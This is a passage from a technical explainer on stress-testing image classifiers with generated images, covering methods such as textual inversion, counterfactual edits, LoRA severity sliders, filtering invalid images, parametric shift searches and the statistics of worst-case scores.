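An early study of ImageNet classifiers shows how the effect of an unintended change can be mistaken for the effect of the intended one. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, a publicly available diffusion model, with "a photo of a plate in the grass" and ran a classifier on the images. Its accuracy was 2%, largely because the generated plates were almost all empty, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. When the researchers generated plates that looked like ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% on ordinary backgrounds and 75% on grass. When they asked for empty plates instead, it fell to 6%. They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the classifier's results confirmed that the missing food had caused the low accuracy.

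In the previous section's formula, a plain prompt changes the factor the tester wants to change, but it also replaces the factor that should stay fixed with whatever was typical of the generator's training data.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced the problem with *textual inversion*, which learns a new "word" for a class from pictures of it. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that steers the removal of noise. Textual inversion freezes the whole model and adjusts only the embedding v of one invented word. It adds noise ε to real images of the class, lets the model predict the noise, and looks for the v that makes the prediction most accurate:

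v* = argmin_v E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, v)‖²,

where x_t is the noisy image at step t and ε_θ is the frozen model's prediction. The resulting word means something like "a plate as in ImageNet", including the usual food and camera angle, and the tester can put it into any prompt. The researchers learned 1,000 such words, one for each ImageNet class, and used them to build a benchmark with 23 shifts.

The benchmark also showed that ordinary test scores are more informative about some shifts than others. The "in the water" and "studio lighting" shifts lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average. But classifiers that did better on unshifted images also did much better on the water images, while their advantage on the studio lighting images was smaller.

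Every prompt still produces a new scene, so a picture of a plate on grass has no exact counterpart showing the same plate on a table. The tester can compare average accuracy between the grass and table pictures, but can't tell which change made the classifier fail on a particular picture.

### Editing a real photograph

An altered image made from a real photograph can be compared with the original. A *counterfactual image* shows how a real image might have looked if one attribute had been different; researchers make them from medical scans as well as photographs. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the process for ImageNet. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object in the scene. A filter discards edits that would change the label. The method then finds the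 noise and settings from which Stable Diffusion can rebuild the original photograph, and runs Stable Diffusion again with the new caption. During part of this run, it reuses the original's *attention maps*, the internal values that link regions of the picture to one another and to the words, which keeps the layout similar.

A ResNet-50 classifier correctly labeled a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled" with 53% confidence. After an edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers but kept the sled, the classifier labeled the image "standard schnauzer" with 80% confidence. It had apparently relied on the breed of dog.

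As a control, Prabhu and colleagues rebuilt the photographs without editing them. ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.86% on both the originals and the rebuilt versions, but 74.01% on the edited versions. Three other classifiers were between 4.2 and 8.0 points less accurate on the edited versions than on the originals. Rebuilding therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, so the edits must have caused the drop.

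Some of that drop may come from bad edits. When 15 people reviewed 50 edited images, they judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. The other 5% is large relative to a drop of 5.8 points, though Prabhu and colleagues consider these failures too rare to matter much. If ResNet-50 would have classified about 80% of those images correctly before the edit and classified none correctly afterwards, they alone could account for 4 points. One such edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Other edits changed more than the caption did. For example, replacing "woman" with "lifeguard" also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender.

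Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, but testers still prompt them in much the same way. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement and edits features that shouldn't matter. One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. Changing only the other vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal repeatedly made the system break this rule. In Mars rover images, a generated dust storm made a model miss large rocks.

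Such a test is valid only if the edit preserves the conditions of the requirement. If the editor also moves the other vehicle into the next lane, accelerating may be correct. Mozumder and colleagues report that their edited images satisfied the conditions, but unwanted changes remain common enough that newer work measures them directly. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute. It scores an edit on whether the requested change appears and on how much a vision-language model's confidence in the other attributes changes.

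All these edits are all-or-nothing, so an image either has snow or doesn't. One simple way to vary the amount of change is to count edits. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) adds one element to a caption per round and generates a new image each time. In one example, a dragonfly first gets a blurred pond behind it, then tiny orbiting planets around it, then a porcelain teacup to perch on. Average accuracy across four ImageNet classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Each round keeps the edit on which a stand-in classifier does worst, so these figures are for deliberately difficult images. The count also doesn't measure the strength of any one change, because each round adds a different element rather than intensifying an earlier one.

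### A slider for each change

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built sliders that each apply one change to a generated picture at any strength. Each slider is a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, a small set of numbers that adjusts the generator's weights. For each weight matrix it adjusts, the adapter learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. A full set of changes to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 has only 8,000.

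If θ stands for the original weights and θ_LoRA for the learned change, the weights at severity s are

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and a larger s moves its weights further in the same direction. Because s can take any value, the tester can add a little more snow to the same picture.

To train the adapter for snowy foxes, say, Dünkel and colleagues use two descriptions, c for "fox" and c₊ for "fox in heavy snow". The adapter should make the generator's response to the plain description follow

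p_θ*(X | c) ∝ p_θ(X | c) · p_θ(X | c₊)^η,

where η is a constant fixed in advance. Images that fit the snowy description become more likely, while the first factor continues to favour images that look like foxes. In practice the training works on noise predictions: given the plain description, the adapted model learns to output the sum of the original model's predictions for the two descriptions. The researchers train a separate adapter for every combination of class and shift, because snow doesn't look the same on a fox as on a school bus.

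CNS-Bench runs the first 25% of the diffusion steps with the original weights and switches the adapter on for the remaining 75%. A diffusion model forms the coarse structure of a picture first, so an adapter that is active from the start can change the animal's pose or move it across the frame, and a classifier might then fail because of the new pose. Every picture in a series also starts from the same random noise, so the fox stays in roughly the same place while the weather around it gets worse.

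The benchmark has 14 shifts. Eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. Six are weather or air conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Each comes at five severities, from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, plus an unshifted version. Covering 100 ImageNet classes required 1,400 adapters. Training them took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took another 350. Adding a class or a shift therefore takes much more computation than writing another prompt, though the adapters are public and can be reused.

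### One image and its failure point

With a slider, the tester can ask how far a change must go before the predictor gets a given image wrong. Dünkel and colleagues define the *failure point* of an image of class c as

s_fail = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c},

where X(S) is the image at severity S and f is the predictor. In words, it is the lowest severity at which the answer is wrong. Here is an invented series for one picture of a red fox:

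| Severity | Picture | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fox on grass | Red fox |
| 0.5 | Slightly paler grass | Red fox |
| 1.0 | A dusting of snow on the ground | Red fox |
| 1.5 | Snow on the ground and on the fox's back | Arctic fox |
| 2.0 | Thick snow, with the red face clearly visible | Red fox |
| 2.5 | Heavy snowfall, with much of the coat white | Arctic fox |

The failure point is 1.5. The predictor is correct again at 2.0, so a benchmark that tested snow only at 2.0 would have recorded a success. The table includes only some of the slider's settings, so the first mistake could be anywhere above 1.0, up to and including 1.5. The tester could generate more images in that range to locate it.

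Images that the predictor gets wrong at severity 0 need to be treated separately, because their failure point of 0 has nothing to do with snow. So do images that it still gets right at 2.5, the top of the scale. Their failure points lie beyond the scale, so entering them in an average as 2.5 would make the predictor look weaker than it is. Reporting the share of images that fail at each severity is safer.

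The distribution of failure points shows whether a predictor degrades gradually or suddenly. In CNS-Bench, snow caused more and more failures as it got heavier, while many failures under the cartoon shift occurred abruptly at a severity of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers began predicting "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, the severity at which they fail depends partly on which labels are available, and a classifier without that label might have failed only at a higher severity.

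### Rankings that change with severity

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows accuracy for five of them, averaged over the 14 shifts. ConvNeXt and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of an image. The other three are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. CLIP was also trained differently, by learning to match images with captions.

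| Classifier | Severity 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% |

CLIP ties for last on unshifted images but ranks first at severities 2.0 and 2.5. The ranking can also change within a single type of shift. Under the painting shift, the plain vision transformer (ViT) beat the other architectures at low severity but did worse than them at high severity. Under the cartoon shift, the order stayed the same at every severity. The best classifier for a place with occasional light snow might therefore differ from the best one for a place with blizzards, and a single average would hide this.

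The ranking of classifiers also depends on whether one measures accuracy or loss of accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues summarise robustness with a relative error, which adds up how much a classifier's error rises above its error on unshifted images and divides the total by the same quantity for AlexNet, an older reference network. Lower values are better, so DeiT3-B, at 0.610, counts as more robust than ConvNeXt-B, at 0.686. Yet ConvNeXt-B is at least as accurate at every severity in the table, and scores worse only because its accuracy starts higher and falls further. The accuracy column is therefore more useful to someone who only wants correct classifications in snow.

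Larger versions of the same classifier generally lost less accuracy, but they also started out more accurate. When the researchers corrected for starting accuracy, size no longer explained any improvement.

### Testing on unshifted images first

These comparisons mean little unless the generated images are sound. As with tables, the first check is the predictor's accuracy on generated data with no shift. Dünkel and colleagues measured this for a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 0.68 with plain prompts and 0.74 with words learned by textual inversion. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far one collection of images is from another, fell from 33.8 to 27.1. So even without added weather, the generator's version of the classes caused six points of the error under plain prompts.

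Unshifted generated images are the right baseline for measuring the effect of a shift. Suppose a predictor scores 80% on real photographs, 74% on generated images without snow and 60% on generated images with snow. The score drops 20 points from the real photographs to the snowy images, but 6 of those points are lost without any snow, so the simulated snow accounts for 14.

Newer generators may pass this check more easily. Sivakumar and colleagues generated images of ImageNet classes from plain prompts with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and found that no classifier lost more than about one percentage point of accuracy and some improved.

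Even when accuracy matches, generated images may still differ from real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes using four recent generators to copy real photographs of big cats and bears. People had trouble telling the copies from the originals, but a neural network told them apart easily. The copies therefore still differ in some way that a predictor could respond to, and this difference may matter more once a shift has moved the image away from familiar cases. However, among classifiers trained only on the synthetic images, error on synthetic test images roughly indicated error on real ones.

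### Removing images that no longer show the class

As severity increases, the generated image sometimes no longer shows the original object. A fox becomes a white mound, or a saxophone turns into a tangle of brass. Calling the mound a fox would be wrong, but the image is still labeled "red fox", so any other answer is counted as an error.

Dünkel and colleagues had people label generated pictures to find out how often this happens. They began with 2,966 starting pictures that were sound at severity 0, and applied either snow or the cartoon style. Graduate students examined the doubtful results, two to each picture. The share that no longer clearly showed the class rose steeply:

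| Severity | Still clearly in class | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 2,906 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 8% |
| 2.0 | 2,498 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 29% |

Without a filter, flaws in the generated images could therefore lower a predictor's measured score by up to 29 points at the highest severity. This error also grows with severity, so it looks just like a predictor failing gradually.

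The obvious filter uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches the caption "A picture of a fox" and discards poor matches. It caught 90% of the images that no longer showed their class, but it also discarded 36% of the valid ones. An image of a fox half hidden by snow is valid, but it matches the caption less well than one of a fox in sunshine. The filter therefore tends to discard difficult images, which makes the predictor look more robust than it is.

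The combined filter in CNS-Bench makes four comparisons. Two use CLIP to compare the image with two captions, one that mentions the shift and one that doesn't. The other two compare the image with its unshifted version, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. The filter removes an image if at least two scores fall below their thresholds. It caught 88% of the invalid images, almost as many as CLIP alone, but discarded only 12% of the valid ones.

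An invented example shows how this affects a score. Of 1,000 snowy images, 200 have lost the object and 800 are valid. Snow heavily covers 240 of the valid images. The predictor gets 40% of those right and 90% of the other valid ones, so its true accuracy is 75%. The example assumes that both filters have the error rates above, and that two-thirds of the valid images they discard are heavily snow-covered.

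| | Valid images kept | Heavily snow-covered among them | Invalid images kept | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 800 | 240 | 0 | 75% |
| No filter | 800 | 240 | 200 | 60% |
| CLIP alone | 512 | 48 | 20 | 82% |
| Combined filter | 704 | 176 | 24 | 75% |

Using no filter makes the predictor look worse than it is, and using CLIP alone makes it look better. The combined filter gives the right answer here partly by luck, because the difficult images it discards and the invalid ones it keeps have opposite effects. In the real data, ResNet-50's accuracy fell at about the same rate on images that passed the combined filter as on images people had approved, and more slowly on images that passed CLIP alone.

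CNS-Bench uses a series only if the image passes at every severity, so each point on a curve is based on the same starting images. Of the 420,000 images generated, 192,168 remained. People reviewed 300 of these and found only three that no longer showed their class. This filtering limits the benchmark to scenes in which the object stays recognisable even at severity 2.5, and those may be easier than average.

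The filter may also have helped CLIP in the ranking. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the CLIP classifier in the table is right 67.7% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 83.8%, a gap of 16 points. On the benchmark's unshifted images, the gap is 6 points. Selecting pictures that CLIP matches to the right caption would narrow the gap, so CLIP's lead at high severity is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet for a similar reason, but their test still includes classifiers based on the two networks in the filter.

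Other filters make the same two kinds of error. Sivakumar and colleagues filter images with an object detector, which they compared with human answers on 699 images. It rejected 99 images that did show the object and accepted 79 that did not, so about one in six of the accepted images was invalid. The share in the finished test may be higher, because the method then selects images that a classifier gets wrong, and a classifier is very likely to get an image without the object wrong. The invalid images are too few to explain an average accuracy of 24%, but they do mean that the predictors are somewhat better than their scores.

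### Does the slider measure what its label claims?

Even when an image still shows the right class, it may not show more snow than the one before. Dünkel and colleagues checked this by using CLIP again, this time to measure how well each image matched the description of its shift. Raising the severity by 0.5 improved the match in 73% of cases. So for a single image, a failure point of 2.0 doesn't always mean that the predictor tolerated more snow than a failure point of 1.5 would, and averages over many images are more reliable.

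People could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of images at severity 1.0, compared with 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. A predictor that does well at 1.0 has therefore often been tested on changes that a person would barely notice. The scale also has no physical unit, so severity 2 doesn't correspond to any particular depth of snow, and severity 2 fog may not be as strong as severity 2 rain.

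Sliders have since been added to newer models that edit existing pictures. *SliderEdit* (2025) uses low-rank adapters to control the strength of each instruction in systems such as FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. However, *SliderEdit++* (2026) reports that existing sliders still produce sudden jumps and sometimes reverse direction, and that two sliders used together can interfere with each other. To address this, it trains the slider on the whole path between the two ends instead of the ends alone. In this kind of testing, a sudden jump can make failure points cluster at one severity even when the predictor has no special weakness there.

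Even a smooth slider can change more than the intended feature. If most snowy pictures in the generator's training data also have grey skies, adding snow will probably make the sky greyer. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't remove all such associations, so snow isn't always the cause when a prediction model fails on images from the snow slider.

### Generated weather against real weather

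Dünkel and colleagues compared generated weather with real weather using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object under unusual conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training set, then tested it on the 500 photographs of bad weather and on generated images of the same classes with severities up to 3.0.

On the generated images, accuracy stayed at around 95% up to severity 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. On the real photographs, it was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog. Accuracy on the generated images was above these figures at every severity, so no severity setting would have correctly predicted accuracy on the real photographs. Accuracy was lowest in fog in both tests, but the real set had only 24 foggy photographs, which gives a standard error of about 10 points, too large to confirm the ranking of the three conditions.

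Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the real photographs, which differ from the training images in more than weather. Some are noisy or small, and in some the object is partly hidden or out of frame. If this plausible explanation is right, the simulation isolates the effect of weather better than the real test does. But the generated weather may also be too mild, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Comparing real snowy photographs with real clear ones of similar quality would help, because the tester could then compare the drop in accuracy between them with the drop in the simulation.

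There is some evidence that the generated styles resemble real ones. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of generated and ordinary ImageNet images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real paintings, sculptures, cartoons and similar renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2 points. However, an image can be useful for training without giving an accurate forecast.

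### Setting the size of a shift inside the generator

CNS-Bench gives each change a name but has no natural unit for its size. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, take the opposite approach and define the size first. They use a diffusion model in a form that always turns the same latent code, a list of random numbers, into the same image. Choosing a region of codes then amounts to choosing a collection of images. They generate the predictor's training images from one region and its test images from another, and define the intensity of the shift as

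I = 1 − |S_train ∩ S_shift| / |S_shift|,

the share of the test region that lies outside the training region.

In one version, the codes lie on a sphere with thousands of dimensions, and the training region is half of it. The test region is that half rotated by some angle. If the angle is 18 degrees, a tenth of the test region lies outside the training region, so I = 0.1. At 90 degrees, I = 0.5. In a second version, the test region includes the training half and extends beyond its edge. In a third, it extends further from the centre than the training codes.

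The shifted images look much like the originals to people, but classifiers lost accuracy steadily as the intensity of the shift increased. Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to make a classifier more robust, reduced the losses but left a drop of around 10%. For this kind of shift, the range of the training data mattered much more than the amount. Doubling the number of training images from the same region of the latent space made almost no difference, while training on images from the whole space removed the drop entirely.

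Friedman and Chowers also measured the shift in the images themselves, as the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image:

D = (1/M) Σ_x min_y d(x, y),

where x runs over the M test images and y over the training images. The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to D, with a different slope for each classifier. Since D requires no labels, a tester could in principle calculate it for new images as soon as they arrive and read off the expected drop. The slope would have to come from earlier labelled tests, though, and the researchers established the pattern only on small generated images, 32 or 64 pixels across.

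A rotation in latent space also doesn't correspond to a specific real-world change. It may alter colours, shapes and backgrounds together, so a tester who learns that accuracy falls by 10 points at a rotation of 18 degrees still doesn't know how the predictor will perform in snow. The method is better suited to comparing how quickly different predictors degrade than to testing one of them for use in a particular place.

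## Searching for the conditions under which a predictor does worst

The tests described so far start with a change that the tester has picked, such as older patients or heavier snow, so they cover only the changes that somebody thought of, usually one at a time. The alternative is to define a range of possible changes and search it for the one that makes the predictor perform worst. If the predictor does well even under that change, and the search was thorough, it should do well everywhere in the range.

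The range of conditions searched needs limits. Without them, the search for the worst case of a predictor that is right 91% of the time would select a population made up entirely of the other 9% of cases. The predictor's accuracy there would be zero, but no hospital or street has only those cases.

### Changing how often doctors order a test

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses the example of a predictor that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. Doctors are more likely to order the test for sick patients, so knowing that a test was ordered helps the predictor, except at a hospital that tests everybody.

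Let Y be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, let A be the patient's age, and let O be 1 if a doctor ordered the test. The researchers describe a new testing policy as

P_δ(O = 1 | A, Y) = σ(η(A, Y) + δ_0(1 − Y) + δ_1Y),

where η is the log-odds of a test order in the old data and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The shift parameter δ_0 changes how often doctors test healthy patients, and δ_1 does the same for sick ones. The ages, the disease rate and the results that a tested patient would get all stay fixed. Because a test order becomes stronger or weaker evidence of disease, the relation from inputs to label changes, so this is a form of concept shift.

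In one simulation by Thams and colleagues, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Setting δ_0 to 1 raises the rate for healthy patients to 50%, and setting it to 2 raises it to 73%. Without limits on δ_0 and δ_1, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues therefore search only where ‖δ‖ ≤ λ. The length of the vector of shift parameters, ‖δ‖, measures the severity of the shift, and the tester has to choose the limit λ.

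The tester can estimate the loss under a given δ by reweighting the old records, as with the age groups earlier. When δ_0 is 2, a healthy patient who had the test gets a weight of 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7, and a healthy patient who didn't gets a weight of about 0.37. Large weights make the estimate less precise. The reweighted loss can also have many separate peaks, so a search may stop at the wrong one.

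Thams and colleagues replace it with a quadratic approximation around the old data:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g holds the slopes of the loss as each parameter moves away from zero, and the matrix H holds the curvatures. Both come from the old records without reweighting. For a simple shift in testing, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and whether a test was ordered, among patients of the same kind. If the predictor makes more mistakes on tested patients than on similar untested ones, more testing raises the average loss.

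Suppose, for instance, that the predictor is wrong for 30% of healthy patients who had the test and 10% of those who didn't. The approximation for healthy patients is then 15.4 + 3.9δ_0 + 0.9δ_0², in per cent:

| δ_0 | Healthy patients tested | Actual error rate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 73% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 95% | 29.1% | 45.6% |

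The quadratic estimate is good for small shifts, but for large ones it can rise above 30%, which the true error rate can't exceed even if doctors test everyone. Its advantage is that computers can quickly find its highest point within a fixed distance of the origin, a standard problem called the "trust region problem".

The researchers tried the method on a classifier that guesses gender from images of faces. A generative adversarial network made the faces from a list of attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, and 31 shift parameters controlled how common each attribute was in each group. With λ = 2, the worst shifts found by the quadratic method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of these shifts made baldness more common among older women (from 4.7% to 10.9%) and lipstick less common among young women (from 92.4% to 86.8%). It lowered accuracy more than any of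 400 random shifts of the same size. With λ = 8, accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

The same network generated the faces used to measure the "true" accuracies, so the experiment tests the search and not the realism of the faces. The method also covers only recorded attributes. It can make glasses more common but can't change how a face with glasses looks.

### Taking the worst share of the patients

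*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes an earlier method that limits the size of the affected group instead of the change in a policy. The tester chooses which variables must keep the same distribution, which may change, and a proportion of patients, say 40%. The method then looks for the 40% of patients on whom the predictor does worst, taking 40% from every group defined by the fixed variables. If age and disease are fixed, the chosen patients have the same distribution of age and disease as the full set, but their doctors may have ordered tests quite differently.

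This requires no formula for the change, but it is hard to know what proportion is realistic. Thams and colleagues show that in their simulated hospital, any proportion under 27% gives the absurd policy again. Because 27% of the healthy patients had the test and 27% of the sick ones didn't, a subgroup that small can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. With shift parameters, the tester can prevent this by limiting how far δ_0 and δ_1 may differ. Setting that limit still takes judgement, but a hospital manager can more easily say whether a testing rate is plausible than whether "the worst 20%" is.

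Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method against a real second hospital. They evaluated a predictor of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 patients from a hospital where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients. At the second hospital, which had similar patients, the rate was 23%. The 39% of the first hospital's patients that the method identified as worst for the predictor also had a testing rate of 23%, and the predictor's estimated accuracy on them roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The method guarantees only that the real accuracy will be no lower than the estimate, so the match may be partly luck. Accuracy is also a crude measure here because only 2.1% of the first hospital's patients had sepsis, so a predictor that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

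Like reweighting, neither method can cover situations missing from the records. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care when all the data come from an emergency department. A search that uses an image generator can include situations that the records lack.

### Searching combinations of words

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) searched text prompts for combinations of attributes that a classifier handles badly. For pictures of minivans, they varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. The values they listed give 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 combinations, and testing them all at 16 images each would take almost 300,000 images.

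They instead tested 1,230 combinations (19,680 images), chosen so that every trio of values from any three attributes appeared at least once. This is close to the minimum, since covering every trio takes at least 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations. They ranked the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in "minivan", because a few faulty images have little effect on a median.

One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows. When the researchers changed only the size, colour, weather or background, at most 3% of the images got that label, so testing one change at a time would have missed this failure. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plough that would distinguish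 them from minivans.

Prompting for each combination also matters. The researchers generated 40,000 images from the plain prompt "An image of a car" and checked them for 100 combinations of colour, background and car type, some of which hardly ever appeared.

Newer searches use earlier results to choose each test. In *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025), a language model proposes conditions for testing an aircraft detector from 1,440 combinations, while a statistical model tracks where failures are likely. In trials on coloured digits, the method worked better when failures followed a pattern than when they were scattered at random.

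### Moving along named attributes

A prompt either mentions a beard or doesn't. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) describes a search that can add part of a beard, some lipstick and a slight smile to the same face. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network whose latent code controls the style of a picture. The tester types in the attributes, and CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, helps to find a direction in the latent space for each one. The edited image is

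x̂ = G(s + Σ_i w_i d_i),

where G is the generator, s the code of the original face, d_i the direction for attribute i, and w_i how far to move along it.

The search starts with all w_i at zero and adjusts them step by step, using the gradient of a loss with three parts. The first part falls as the classifier's prediction moves away from its original prediction. The second rises if the overall structure of the image changes. The third rises if CLIP detects a change in the attribute the classifier is meant to recognise, since a glasses detector should change its prediction when glasses are added to a face. A cap on each w_i prevents extreme edits.

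When the search moves along one attribute at a time, the average change in the classifier's output shows how sensitive the classifier is to that attribute. As a check, the researchers trained an age classifier on faces in which nearly all the young people had a fringe and nearly all the older ones didn't. The method correctly ranked the fringe as the attribute with the largest effect.

When the search could combine attributes, it changed an ordinary age classifier's answer for 62% of faces. Adding beards, smiles and lipstick to the list of attributes raised this to 91%, and allowing more steps raised it to 93%, so the percentage depends on how hard the tester searches as well as on the classifier. Each face gets its own worst mixture of edits, so the 93% doesn't mean that accuracy would be 7% in any real place. To measure accuracy under one condition, the tester would have to apply the same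 edit to a new set of faces.

The gradient search requires access to the predictor's internal calculations. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use a genetic algorithm that needs only the predictor's confidence scores. It randomly varies a latent code, keeps the variations for which the correct class's score is least above the next highest score, and combines and varies those again until the predictor makes a mistake. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves each image's code towards examples of other classes, and reports that this search exposes more faults than comparable latent-space searches.

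### Why the worst score is too low

Suppose a tester tries 200 conditions with 50 images each, and the predictor's true accuracy is 90% in all of them. No condition is worse than the others, but the 200 scores will differ by chance, and the tester will look at the lowest.

The number of mistakes in one condition follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a 10% chance of a mistake in each. The average is 5 mistakes and the standard deviation is about 2.1. If p is the chance that one condition reaches a given number of mistakes, the chance that at least one of the 200 conditions reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^200.

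| Mistakes in 50 images | Score | Chance for one condition | Chance for at least one of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 80% or less | 2.5% | 99% |
| 11 or more | 78% or less | 0.9% | 85% |
| 12 or more | 76% or less | 0.3% | 48% |
| 13 or more | 74% or less | 0.1% | 18% |

On average, the worst score will be about 77%. A report that the predictor's accuracy "falls to 77% in the worst condition" would be wrong by 13 points, even if every image were perfect.

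The conditions that score worst in a search do so partly because of bad luck in which images were drawn. The remedy is to test those conditions again on new images and report only the new scores. With 400 new images, a condition whose true accuracy is 90% will score about 90%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Including the old images would bias the score downward, because the condition was selected for its low score on them.

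Retesting a shortlist is also better than retesting only the lowest-scoring condition. Suppose one of the 200 conditions really is bad, with a true accuracy of 75%. It has about a 91% chance of scoring 82% or less in the first round. Around 12 of the other conditions will also score that low by chance. Retesting all these low-scoring conditions on 400 images each takes about 5,000 images beyond the original 10,000, and will almost certainly separate the bad condition from the rest. Testing every condition on 400 images from the start would take 80,000.

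This error occurred in Thams and colleagues' experiment with faces. Besides using the quadratic method, they searched for the worst shift using the reweighted estimates directly. For the shifts that this search chose, the estimated accuracy averaged 82.1%, but the true accuracy was 88.9%, so the estimated drop was 9.1 points and the real one was 2.3. Reweighting was off by only about 1 point on average for the shifts chosen by the quadratic method, so the larger error came from picking the lowest of many noisy estimates. The direct search also found less harmful shifts than the quadratic method did in 96% of the trials.

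Subbaswamy and colleagues guarded against the problem by splitting the data. They used one part to fit the models that determine which patients count as the worst share, and another to measure the loss. Metzen and colleagues searched with 16 images per combination, then generated 400 or 1,000 for the combinations they reported in detail.

### When the generator is at fault

Testing on new images from the same generator corrects for bad luck, but not for a generator that draws the condition wrongly. A search makes this problem worse because it selects for mistakes, and the predictor's answer is nearly always counted as a mistake when the picture no longer shows the right object.

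As a predictor gets better on valid images, invalid images account for a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose 2% of generated images are invalid and the predictor's answer counts as wrong on 90% of them. If it is also wrong on 5% of the valid images, invalid images make up 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%, of its apparent failures. That share rises to 65% if the predictor is wrong on only 1% of the valid images.

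In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) searched StyleGAN's latent space for images that changed classifiers' predictions, then asked people whether the images still showed the intended class. Only 11 of 25 handwritten digits did, and 13 of 25 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Pulling each latent code w towards the average code w̄, using w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄) with ψ = 0.6, raised the number of valid images to 20 and 17 out of 25. The images also became more alike, so a smaller ψ may make the search miss unusual but genuine failures.

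A less obvious flaw is an image that shows the right object in the wrong condition. Metzen and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 classifier often mistook large green minivans in "lightning" for police vans, but the generator had usually produced a well-lit scene instead of a storm. The classifier also did badly on a combination with "people" in the background, but many of those images contained no people. The classifier's mistakes may be real in both cases, but a tester who relied on the prompt would warn users about the wrong condition.

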